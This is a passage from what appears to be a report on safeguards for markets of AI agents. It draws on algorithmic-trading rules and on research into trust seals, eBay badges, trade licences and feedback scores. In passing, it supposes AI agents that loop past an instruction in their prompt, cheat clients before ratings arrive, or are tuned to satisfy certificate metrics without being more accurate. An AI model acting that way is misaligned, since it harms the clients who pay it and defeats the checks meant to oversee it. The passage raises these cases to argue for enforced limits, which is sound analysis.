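The EU rules on algorithmic trading do not specifically mention AI, so ESMA explains in a briefing how to apply them to it. ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider testing the algorithm again, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, and should allow for AI when setting their limits, even if it only produces signals for a conventional algorithm to trade on. The EU's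 AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

Limits on individual firms may miss a problem that many programs create together. Suppose one group of agents buys when prices rise and sells when they fall, pushing prices further in the same direction, while another group does the reverse. Both groups can produce price swings of the same size in any one period, but they differ in whether a move tends to continue or reverse in the next. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) proves, for its model, that limits on volatility, losses or turnover cannot distinguish stabilising groups from destabilising ones, while statistics that follow the market over time can.

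A pilot study in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) suggests that volatility is a poor trigger for intervention. Agents that it classed as rational produced the largest price swings but not the longest-lasting stress. Rules that penalise all volatility could therefore discourage useful trading. The study was set in cryptocurrency trading, where venues largely lack circuit breakers and similar tools.

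### What carries over to agent markets

Of the requirements for trading algorithms, a known legal owner is the easiest for agent markets to copy. Under the EU rules, a firm is responsible for its algorithms even when it bought them from someone else. An agent market could likewise hold an operator responsible for an agent that runs on another company's model. ESMA also wants firms to be able to shut down a vendor's algorithm without the vendor's consent, and the same ability would be useful to anyone who hires an agent.

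Hard limits also carry over well to AI agents, provided the agent cannot change them. If an agent sent to buy one $5 report got stuck in a loop and bought it once a second, it would spend $18,000 in an hour. A throttle of ten purchases would stop it at $50. The payment provider should enforce the throttle, because a malfunctioning agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. ESMA applies the same principle to human traders, who must not be able to override a hard limit or get around it by splitting up an order.

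Price collars are harder to transfer to agent markets, because a one-off contract review has no current market price to compare an order with, as a heavily traded share does. Spending limits also don't check quality, so the planner could stay within its budget and still pay for a wrong summary.

A shared test environment would also help, especially for basic functions such as making a payment or cancelling an order. Testing how agents behave is much harder. A trading algorithm mostly chooses among prices, quantities and times, and ESMA expects each strategy to be distinguishable and testable. But an agent that negotiates in ordinary language may take a different approach to every job, and no simulator can cover everything a seller might write to it. The FCA's finding about vendors is also a warning, because the many operators that build agents on another company's model would normally rely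 on somebody else's tests.

Exchanges can investigate every applicant because they deal directly with a limited number of licensed members. An open agent market might have many thousands of operators. The EU rules suggest a way to check more of them. A member can give its own clients electronic access to the exchange, but it must first look into each client's ownership, trading strategies, controls and, where available, disciplinary record. It then applies its own limits to the client's orders and remains responsible for them. Licensed intermediaries could vouch for agents in the same way, and could lose their licences if they did so carelessly. However, the cost would be hard to recover from payments of a few cents.

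## Trust seals, seller badges and trade licences

A certificate is easiest to judge in a market where only some sellers hold one, because researchers can compare how certified and uncertified sellers treat their customers. Researchers have made this comparison in online commerce for privacy seals on websites, eBay's badge for its best sellers, and the licences of tradespeople such as plumbers and electricians.

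### Privacy seals on websites

By the late 1990s, website owners could pay a certifier for a seal to display on sign-up and payment pages. The best-known seals came from TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He compared about half a million of the most visited websites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also took the programs a site offered, installed them on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed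 that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal should have made visitors more wary. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal is good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

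P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, was more common among untrustworthy sites. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for each site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

A trust seal can attract untrustworthy sites because they have more to gain from it than honest ones. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and brings in 10,000 extra sign-ups. An honest site that earns 30 cents from each sign-up would gain only $3,000, so it doesn't buy the seal. A site that also sells the addresses to spammers might earn $1 from each, or $10,000, so it does. If the certifier refused sites that sold addresses, the second site would have to give up its extra income to qualify.

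TRUSTe's rules did not ban spyware from a site's downloads or limit how many emails the site could send. One certified site, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test address registered there received 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said two of the four sites Edelman singled out were no longer in its programme and that a database error had put a third on its list. Removing those three would leave 47 bad sites out of 921, still about twice the rate elsewhere. SiteAdvisor's strictness could explain the gap only if it was harder on TRUSTe's members than on similar sites. TRUSTe was right that the two organisations measured different things, since a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still send its users excessive email. But Edelman argues that users took the seal as a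 general sign of good conduct, so spam and spyware mattered to users whether or not the rules covered them.

TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating from SiteAdvisor, but 1.8% of members in January 2000 did, and 3.4% of the full membership in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he used each site's current rating for those years too. He suggests that reputable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less reputable sites could then profit from it until users noticed. If some users never notice, a worthless seal can last indefinitely.

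BBBOnLine did more to check its applicants than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. To join BBBOnLine, a site had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on privacy. BBBOnLine's better result rests on very few sites. Of its 287 members, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the average rate, and the difference was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions.

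The extra checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. It checked the members of its separate "reliability" seal, about 50,000 in all, less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

### eBay's badge for top sellers

eBay issues its own certificate, a badge that buyers see on a seller's listings. Until 2009 it gave a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with enough sales and good feedback from buyers. In September of that year it replaced this with a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which was harder to get. Low ratings of one or two stars could make up no more than about 0.5% of a seller's transactions, and the same limit applied to buyers' complaints, which eBay had not previously counted. In return, sellers got a 20% discount on eBay's commission and a higher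 place in search results. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) used the change to study how a certificate's strictness affects a market. Their model has good, middling and poor sellers, and buyers who see only the badge. Suppose the three groups are equally large and their goods are worth $100, $80 and $40 to a buyer. If good and middling sellers both hold a lax badge, buyers will pay $90 for a badged seller's goods and $40 for anyone else's. A strict badge that only good sellers hold raises those prices to $100 and $60. Good sellers gain $10. Poor sellers gain $20 because buyers can no longer tell them from middling sellers, who lose $30. The model therefore predicts that a stricter badge will draw in more good and poor sellers and fewer middling ones. Middling sellers can avoid the loss by working harder to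 earn the new badge.

To test this, Hui and colleagues compared about 400 product categories between October 2008 and September 2010. The new rules were the same in every category, but they disqualified under 10% of badged sellers in some and as many as half in others. If the badge mattered, the market should have changed most in the categories where the largest share of badged sellers lost it.

Hui and colleagues measured a seller's quality by the share of all its transactions that drew positive feedback, so a transaction without feedback counted against the seller. Their main results for new entrants covered only those still selling in their second year, which left out anyone who cheated a few buyers and disappeared. The results were similar when the study included sellers who had left.

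For each further 10% drop in the share of badged sellers, a category gained about 1.2% more entrants in the first three months. Most of these were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category. The increase in entrants faded after six months, but their average quality, up about 0.6% at first, was still up about 0.4% in the second half of the year.

The clearest improvement was among the best fifth of entrants. Hui says in the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) that a stricter badge also brings in more sellers of very low quality. The 2019 draft has weaker evidence for this, because the changes among the lower groups of entrants were too small to distinguish from chance. Exits showed the reverse pattern, with more sellers leaving from the middle of the quality range and fewer from the extremes.

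Established sellers changed less. Over the first six months, the sellers who clearly improved were those who lost the badge and regained it within three months. This suggests that quality rose mostly because the mix of sellers changed, and only a little because sellers tried harder.

Prices moved as the model predicted. In the three months after the change, sellers who had no badge before or after it charged about 2.7% more relative to the average price of the same product. Sellers who kept their badge charged about 5.4% more, and those who lost it charged about 0.6% less.

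Hui and colleagues also roughly estimated the benefit to buyers. In an eBay auction, the winner's highest bid indicates what the item is worth to them, and they usually pay less. This difference grew by about 2% on average, and by more in categories where a larger share of transactions had gone badly. It reflects what buyers expected when they bid, so the increase doesn't show that fewer of them were cheated. Complaints and low ratings are closer to a measure of harm. When Hui and colleagues used these instead of positive feedback, the results were in the same direction, but some were not statistically significant.

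A stricter badge does not suit every market. Hui gives the example of Uber, where passengers need an adequate driver more than an outstanding one. A lower bar would separate the worst drivers from everyone else. A lower bar may also suit agents doing routine work, where a client mainly wants to avoid the few that would cheat or make serious mistakes.

### Licences for home repairs

A licence differs from a seal or badge because the law can forbid unlicensed people to do the work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studies licences on a large US platform where customers describe a home improvement job and professionals send quotes. Professionals can submit a licence to the platform, which verifies it and shows the result on their profile.

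Farronato and colleagues tested whether customers cared about licence verification by following the same professionals before and after the platform verified their licence. This part of the study covered 4.5 million bids on 1.7 million requests. Verification had no detectable effect on a professional's chance of being hired or on the prices they quoted, even for jobs with an expected price above $500, where a customer has more to lose. A professional's first review did raise their chance of being hired.

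The study found some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If so, a licence should help most when a professional has no record. But the study found no clear extra benefit from a licence for professionals with no previous hires through the platform, although that estimate was imprecise.

A separate survey of 5,215 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements helps explain the lack of interest. About 61% said they knew that their provider had a licence, but roughly half of those learned it from the contract they signed. Only 4% of all respondents had checked a government website. More than a third did not know whether the law required a licence for the job. Even so, 53% favoured requiring one and only 16% were opposed. Many people may therefore want licensing so that they don't have to check.

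Licensing could benefit even customers who ignore it, if the rules kept bad professionals out. Farronato and colleagues tested this by comparing the same kinds of work in states with stricter and looser requirements. They examined 1.1 million requests, controlling for location, date, type of work and job details. The table shows the change associated with a one-unit rise in their strictness index.

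| Outcome | Average | Change with stricter licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes per request | 1.95 | 0.025 fewer |
| Quoted price | $1,111 | 2.2% higher |
| Price paid | $540 | 1.9% higher |
| Requests that led to a hire | 16% | 0.12 percentage points lower |
| Hires that led to a five-star review | 48% | No detectable change |
| Hires after which the customer used the platform again | 23% | 0.22 percentage points lower |

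Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. The data rule out an increase of more than about 0.3 percentage points in the share of five-star reviews. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be, because states with strict rules may differ in other ways that it missed.

A brief from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, reports that in more than 20 million searches on a home services platform, customers were less likely to find someone to do a task when the state required a licence for it. A later study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023), reviewed three papers on digital platforms, including the one by Farronato and colleagues. It concluded that licensing had raised prices without improving customers' ratings or the platforms' own measures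 of safety.

Even so, licensing may prevent rare disasters that these measures miss. A customer can give an electrician five stars because the lights work, and learn years later that the wiring was dangerous. Suppose one job in 10,000 causes a fire that does $300,000 of damage, and a stricter licence halves that risk. The licence would save an average of $15 a job, more than the roughly $10 it adds to the price. But even if every fire had led to a review below five stars, the stricter licence would have raised the share of five-star reviews by only 0.005 percentage points, too little for the study to detect. To find out whether licensing prevents such disasters, researchers would need records of fires, injuries and insurance claims.

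Customers seem to value licensed work. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that customers' greater willingness to pay for it offsets 80% of the price rise that licensing causes in the US. After including the costs to workers, they found an average loss equal to 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation. Workers bore 70% of that loss. The results were better in occupations where licensing is more common, which is consistent with states licensing the work where it does the most good. But willingness to pay depends on what customers believe about a licence, and the survey suggests that many know little about it.

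### What makes a certificate informative

A certifier that charges for each seal has a reason to be lenient, because it earns nothing when it rejects an applicant (Edelman, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). This cannot be the whole explanation for TRUSTe's poor result, because BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999. Edelman thinks the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation and its local evaluators protected it from the temptation to approve everyone.

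TRUSTe also lost little when it wrongly certified a site, and it told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent approvals, which would give them a reason to reject bad applicants. Insurers that certified AI agents, as in the DeepMind proposal, would already have that reason.

The standard must also be harder for a bad participant to meet than for a good one. A high fee does not achieve this if cheats earn more from the certificate, as in the example of the site that sold addresses. A rule that everyone must already obey does not achieve it either. TRUSTe's first listed requirement was a way to unsubscribe from emails, which was already compulsory under US law. eBay's limit on complaints was more selective, because a seller who regularly shipped faulty goods would exceed it. A compulsory training course may do little to separate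 careful tradespeople from careless ones, since both can sit through it.

Certifiers also have to decide whether to measure what sellers do or what buyers think of the result. Buyers' reports are closer to what buyers care about, but they can count against sellers for things outside the sellers' control. In 2016 eBay removed most buyers' reports from the criteria for its badge and added direct measures of service, such as fast shipping. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) found in *Designing Quality Certificates* that sellers improved on the new measures, partly because a clearer threshold encouraged some to do just enough to reach it. Sales also shifted towards large sellers. Likewise, if a certificate measured how quickly an agent answers and whether it delivers on time, its operator could tune it to do better on both without making its answers more accurate.

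A certificate is weak evidence of its holder's current behaviour if the issuer rarely revokes certificates. TRUSTe revoked only two in its first ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change by a member. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and cleared the company. The New York attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to. eBay, by contrast, reviewed its sellers every month and had its own records of their transactions and disputes, so it did not have to rely on what they told it.

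A voluntary certificate also works only if buyers notice it and understand what it covers. Elfenbein and co-authors found that on eBay's UK site, the top-rated badge helped sellers most when few competitors had one, when the market was crowded and when the seller had a short record. But noticing a certificate doesn't help buyers if it is misleading. Edelman cites evidence from price comparison sites that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers, yet TRUSTe's results show that a seal might mean little.

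AI agents could check certificates much more often than people do, because looking up a record before each purchase takes them little effort. However, when Farronato and colleagues tried to confirm tradespeople's licences by hand on state websites, they often struggled. They suggested that some licences had expired or were under a different name from the one on the platform. An agent would face the same difficulty unless the registry listed each certificate's expiry date and the exact name and version it covered.

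## eBay: what feedback scores did to bad transactions

On eBay, earlier customers judge sellers, as a certifier does before granting a seal or a licence. Economists have studied eBay's feedback since its early years, so it is a good place to look for evidence that scores reduce harmful transactions as well as change prices.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, sorted the complaints behind sellers' first negative ratings. Of these, 22% were about misrepresented items, 15% about damaged items and 10% about items that never arrived. Another 19% were about poor communication, so a negative rating is only a rough sign that a buyer lost money.

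### How eBay built and changed the score

eBay introduced feedback in February 1996, a few months after its first auction. Buyers and sellers could rate each other positive, neutral or negative and add a comment. At first any user could rate any other, but since 2000 each rating has had to relate to a particular sale.

eBay summarises the ratings in two numbers. The feedback score is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so it mostly reflects how much someone has traded. The percentage positive is the share of ratings that are positive. A seller with 990 positive ratings and 10 negative ones has a score of 980 and a percentage positive of 99%. A sale that nobody rates affects neither number.

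eBay has changed the system several times since, partly because users complained of unfair ratings (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2013, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*).

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | eBay began to show the percentage positive next to the seller's name |
| May 2007 | Buyers could also give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only the averages |
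| May 2008 | Sellers could no longer give buyers neutral or negative ratings |
| By 2015 | A buyer protection programme let buyers take a complaint straight to eBay and possibly get their money back |

Before 2003, buyers had to open another page and work out a seller's percentage of negative ratings themselves. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that prices became more sensitive to this percentage once eBay displayed it, so even a change of display seems to have mattered.

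### What buyers pay for a good score

The best evidence on price comes from a field experiment in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006). An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under a new one. His usual identity had about 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, while the new identities had about 15 positive ratings at most. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under his usual identity, by 8.1% of the selling price.

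Comparing different sellers would not have isolated the effect of the ratings, because a well-rated seller may also write better listings. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's data, for example, one extra percentage point of negative ratings went with a 7.5% lower price, but the link disappeared once they accounted for a single seller with nearly half the market for one laptop model.

The postcard experiment shows that a good record causes higher prices. Because the same dealer filled every order, buyers who chose his new identities got the same service for less, so the experiment can't show that a good record protects buyers.

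A smaller experiment compared new seller identities with and without negative ratings. In a working paper also called *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) reported that one or two negative ratings had no effect on price, even though these identities had few positive ratings to offset them. Buyers did, however, pay more to sellers with long records.

### Whether sellers with better scores behave better

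The economists Jin and Kato tested whether feedback scores predict honesty by buying baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. According to Cabral and Hortaçsu, they bought cards that had not been professionally graded but whose sellers stated a grade, then sent them to the official grading agency. Sellers with better reputations were more honest about the grade. But the differences in price between well-rated and poorly rated sellers did not fully make up for the losses buyers could expect from dishonesty.

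This is stronger evidence about harm than a count of complaints, because a professional grader can spot an exaggeration that the buyer would miss. It suggests that scores help distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones, but it does not show that the rating system made anyone more honest, since honest sellers would have earned better scores anyway.

A feedback score can discipline sellers only if a bad rating hurts them. Cabral and Hortaçsu tested this by following 819 sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies (collectible soft toys), using the number of ratings as a stand-in for the number of sales. Laptop sellers' sales grew by about 7% a week in the month before their first negative rating and shrank by about 7% a week in the month after it. Later negative ratings had much less effect.

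A seller whose service was getting worse might have lost sales even without the bad rating. Cabral and Hortaçsu therefore looked at 41 negative ratings with comments full of praise, where the buyer had evidently clicked "negative" by mistake. Sales growth fell just as sharply, from about 14% a week to −12%. These mistakes had nothing to do with the quality of service, so the rating itself probably caused the fall.

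The effect on sellers' conduct is less clear. Sellers made an average of 241 sales before their first negative rating but only another 189 before their second. Cabral and Hortaçsu think some sellers work hard to protect a spotless record and make less effort once they have lost it. They looked for signs that buyers had become harsher instead, and found none. A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the later one nastier 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

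*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) provides evidence that buyers do become harsher after a seller receives a negative rating. It also uses mistaken negative ratings, in this case ones that eBay later removed with the buyer's agreement. Some sales took place before the mistaken rating but were rated after it, so the seller could not have handled them differently in response. The chance of a negative rating on these sales was still about one percentage point higher. That is a large increase, since only about 2.6% of all ratings were neutral or negative. The increase was much the same for sales made after the mistaken rating, which suggests that sellers' conduct hardly changed.

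One weakness of this test is that sales made before the mistaken rating but rated after it tend to be those that buyers were slow to rate, and late ratings on eBay are more often negative. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that sellers make less effort after a first bad rating. It also means that one wrong rating can lead to others, which would matter in a market that automatically suspended any agent whose score fell.

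### Sellers who are about to leave

A seller who plans to quit has little reason to protect a reputation. Cabral and Hortaçsu checked which sellers in their sample had stopped trading by January 2004. Among those whose records they could still read, 4.4% of the last 25 ratings were negative (counting neutral ratings as negative), compared with 1.6% over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negative ones in her last 25 sales, after 54 in all her earlier sales.

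Gatta and colleagues' model predicts this pattern when an agent gains more by cheating than by keeping its reputation. But the pattern doesn't prove that the sellers planned to cheat. A seller who falls ill or runs out of money may ship late and then close the shop. The figure may also be too low, because it leaves out 104 accounts that no longer existed, which could include the worst cases.

That seller's last customers would have had almost no warning from her score. Eleven more negative ratings would have lowered her lifetime percentage of positive ratings from 99.76% to 99.72%. A percentage based on recent sales reacts faster, and eBay later counted only ratings from the past 12 months. But for a seller this large, a bad final week could still have little effect on a 12-month percentage.

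### Why buyers were afraid to complain

When eBay buyers and sellers could both rate each other, a buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one back. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, found signs of this in 700,000 eBay sales from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left ratings about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. Much of this was friendly, with sellers offering to trade positive ratings. But when both ratings were neutral or negative, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time, often very soon after the buyer.

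Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, measured the risk that buyers of electronics faced when they rated a seller. When the buyer rated first and left a neutral or negative rating, the seller gave one in return 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% when the buyer's rating was positive. Deals that disappointed both sides can't explain the whole pattern, because when sellers rated first, only about 1% of their ratings were neutral or negative.

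Retaliation was useful to sellers because the two sides could agree to withdraw their ratings. Bolton and colleagues found that the pair later did so in about 27% of cases when the seller had answered a negative rating with another, compared with about 3% when the seller had left a negative rating without first receiving one. Buyers had reason to give in because many hoped to become sellers, and eBay's main listing page did not separate ratings earned by buying from those earned by selling. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's study, between 22% and 38% of sellers, depending on the product, had started out mainly as buyers.

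eBay asked Bolton and colleagues for advice, and they considered two remedies. One was blind feedback, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the time for rating has run out. The other was to keep the existing ratings and add detailed ones that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace. Both remedies carried a risk. Blind feedback would remove the friendly exchange of ratings as well as the threats, so fewer people might bother to rate. With detailed ratings, frightened buyers might give a seller a public "positive" and poor marks in private, leaving two scores that disagreed.

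### Testing the remedies in a laboratory

Bolton and colleagues tested both remedies on 192 students in Cologne, who traded for real money over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a seller's item. The winner paid first, and then the seller chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. If the price was p, the item was worth v to the buyer at full quality, and the seller delivered a share q of that quality, then

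seller's profit = p − 100q

buyer's profit = qv − p.

Suppose an item worth 200 to the buyer sells for 150. Each side gains 50 if the seller delivers full quality, but if the seller delivers nothing, the seller gains 150 and the buyer loses 150. This is a simple case of moral hazard, and the researchers could measure the harm directly because they saw every seller's choice.

Under eBay's old rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains. Detailed ratings raised those gains by 27% and blind feedback raised them by 16%, though the increase from blind feedback could have been due to chance. After controlling for price and time effects, the researchers estimated that quality was about 21 percentage points higher under either remedy than under the old rules. Blind feedback led to fewer ratings, as they had feared. The share of sales rated by buyers fell from about 80% to 68%, and the share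 rated by sellers fell from about 60% to 34%. Detailed ratings caused only a small drop.

Only the feedback rules changed, so the experiment is good evidence that making complaints safer improves conduct. The size of the effect among real traders is less certain. The experiment also reproduced the problem of departing sellers. Under all three sets of rules, quality collapsed in the last rounds, when sellers had few or no future customers to lose.

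eBay introduced detailed ratings worldwide in May 2007. Retaliation continued in the ordinary ratings, however, and a year later eBay stopped sellers from giving negative or neutral ones at all.

### What happened when retaliation ended

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found that negative ratings in electronics fell by 50% after the May 2008 change, even though buyers could now leave them safely, which should have increased their number. Low star ratings fell by 19%, and disputes, in which a buyer takes a complaint to eBay, fell by 17%. The fall in disputes is the most useful of these figures because sellers' ratings of buyers had less effect on whether buyers opened them.

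Klein and colleagues studied the same change by following about 15,000 users from five product categories. They used the detailed star ratings, which were anonymous both before and after the change. Buyers could therefore rate honestly throughout, so a rise in stars probably reflected better service. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76. eBay's star ratings were so tightly bunched that this was like moving from the 40th to the 60th percentile of sellers. Sellers in the lower half improved almost three times as much as those in the upper half.

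The two studies disagree about how the improvement happened. Klein and colleagues found no significant rise in the rate at which sellers left eBay, even among the worst tenth, and concluded that sellers were behaving better. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing business, and the rest to better conduct.

An example shows how they divided up the fall in bad deals. Suppose a careless seller makes 400 of every 1,000 sales and 10% of them go wrong, while a careful seller makes the other 600 and 5% go wrong. That gives 70 bad deals. After the change, the careless seller makes only 200 sales and 10% still go wrong, while the careful seller makes 800 and only 1% go wrong. That gives 28 bad deals, 42 fewer than before.

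- If only the failure rates had changed, there would have been 46 bad deals, so better conduct explains 24 of the 42.
- If only the numbers of sales had changed, there would have been 60, so the shift in business explains 10.
- The other 8 come from the two changes together, and researchers can assign them to either cause.

This is one reason why the estimate is a range. The range also covers different measures of a bad deal.

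Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A professional seller who gives up the business but still sells an old phone now and then has not left eBay, so a count of departures does not include that seller. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan also point out that Klein and colleagues picked their sellers a year before the change, and sellers who survive that long are less likely to quit. When they applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, bad sellers' loss of business accounted for 48% to 58% of the improvement. Both mechanisms probably mattered.

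Neither study had a comparison group of sellers unaffected by the new rule. eBay made other changes at about the same time, such as shortening the period for leaving feedback from 90 days to 60, and Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan accept that they can't rule out other causes. Klein and colleagues have a somewhat stronger case because star ratings had been flat for months and began to rise right after the change. Given this and the laboratory results, ending retaliation probably reduced bad transactions on eBay, but it is uncertain by how much.

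### Silent buyers

Ending retaliation did not make the scores much more varied. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that sellers averaged 99.3% positive feedback in data from 2011 to 2014, with a median of 100%. A seller at 98%, which looks excellent, was in the bottom tenth.

Many unhappy buyers never gave a bad rating, so these high scores do not prove that bad sellers had left. Buyers left a negative rating on only 0.39% of the more than 44 million sales on eBay's US site in October 2011, but they opened a dispute on more than 1%, even though that takes much more effort. Some buyers had reason not to leave negative ratings even after 2008. Nosko and Tadelis cite news reports of a seller who phoned a buyer with threats over a negative rating, and of a buyer who was sued for leaving one.

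If unhappy buyers tend to leave no rating, a missing rating is a bad sign. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided the number of positive ratings a seller received by all of the seller's sales, including unrated ones, and called the result the "effective percent positive".

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Sales without a rating | 20 | 50 |
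| Percentage positive | 99% | 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 82.5% | 66% |

The average seller's effective percent positive was 64%, and sellers differed far more on this measure than on the public one. Buyers from higher-scoring sellers were less likely to leave a negative rating, give low stars or open a dispute. Buyers could not calculate this score because eBay did not show how many sales a seller had made.

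Nosko and Tadelis then tested the effect of steering buyers towards sellers who did well on this measure. For almost three weeks from mid-December 2011, eBay moved such sellers up the search results for a randomly chosen 10% of its US traffic. These shoppers were just as likely to buy something as those who saw the normal results, but 61.9% of them bought again within 180 days, compared with 61.6% of the others. The gap of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about 3,800 extra returning customers among the 1.26 million in the test group. It shrank to about 0.1 points when Nosko and Tadelis allowed for small differences between the groups.

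The effect was small partly because the treatment raised the average effective percent positive of the sellers people bought from by only 0.7 points. Because assignment was random, the result is good evidence that better sellers cause buyers to come back. It does not directly show that fewer people were cheated, since buyers may return for other reasons, such as faster delivery.

Nosko and Tadelis also found that a bad purchase mostly put buyers off eBay as a whole, rather than just the seller responsible. Each seller therefore bears only part of the loss from treating a customer badly, which gives the marketplace a reason to step in. They advise against publishing the effective percent positive, because sellers would then pester buyers who hadn't left ratings. A market of agents could likewise use unrated jobs in its private rankings. It would first have to find out why client agents leave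 jobs unrated, since an agent might skip the rating only because nobody programmed it to leave one.

### How fast buyers can learn from biased ratings

Biased ratings can still be informative if buyers know about the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl built a model with two kinds of seller and surveyed 1,000 US online shoppers about them. On average, the shoppers expected a purchase from a high-quality seller to go well 88% of the time, and one from a "not-so-good" seller to go well 49% of the time. They then used eBay data to estimate how often buyers leave ratings. For a seller whose quality buyers already know, the model's estimate is about 74% after a good experience and 7% after a bad one.

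With these numbers, a high-quality seller would get about 99% positive ratings. Because of the bias, a lower-quality seller would still get about 91%, even though half of its sales go badly. The gap in unrated sales is much wider, at about 34% for the high-quality seller and 60% for the other.

In the model, buyers can tell the two kinds of seller apart with 95% accuracy after 25 sales, or about 17 ratings. This is probably too optimistic for eBay, because Hui, Klein and Stahl assume that buyers can see which earlier sales went unrated. They also assume that a seller's quality never changes, so the result does not apply to a seller who builds up a good record and then starts cheating.

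While buyers are still learning about a not-so-good seller, about 13 of the seller's first 25 sales would go badly. A fast AI agent could make many more bad sales before ratings arrive. Ratings on eBay took about 13 days to arrive on average, so an agent market that relied on ratings would need clients to report much faster.

### The buyer guarantee

Ratings do not repay customers who have already lost money, though they may warn others. eBay originally left buyers to manage that risk themselves. It later began removing bad sellers and offering a buyer protection programme, so buyers no longer had to settle every complaint with the seller.

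Suppose 3% of $100 purchases go completely wrong. Without a guarantee, buyers lose an average of $3 per purchase. If eBay refunds four in five of the affected buyers, the average loss falls to 60 cents. Whether fewer purchases go wrong depends on who pays for the refunds. If eBay recovers the money from the seller, cheating becomes less profitable. If eBay pays, buyers have less reason to avoid badly rated sellers, and some of those sellers may stay in business longer.

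A guarantee can also give the marketplace more information about sellers. Buyers get nothing for leaving a negative rating, but they may get their money back if they complain. eBay can use those complaints against bad sellers, as it did when it counted them in deciding which sellers got its top-seller badge. Other marketplaces have gone further. Nosko and Tadelis note that Amazon held payments to sellers in escrow and removed bad sellers quickly, while the ticket site StubHub handled every dispute and did not tell buyers who the seller was, so buyers had to trust the site rather than a seller's score.

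None of these studies compared eBay with an otherwise identical market without ratings, so how many bad transactions feedback prevented is unknown. The randomised experiments on eBay measured prices and returning customers. The best evidence on harm is about what happens when buyers can complain without fear of retaliation, where the laboratory test and the 2008 change had effects in the same direction. An agent market could easily copy that protection by hiding who left each rating, but it would help only clients who had noticed that something was wrong.

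## Bought reviews and inflated ratings on Amazon and freelance sites

Ratings on eBay were too positive because people feared retaliation and unhappy buyers tended not to leave ratings, but most ratings still came from people who had bought something and formed an opinion of it. When a seller pays for a rating, it no longer reflects such an opinion. Ratings can also become uninformative without any dishonesty, if raters gradually become more generous until nearly everyone has top marks.

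### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

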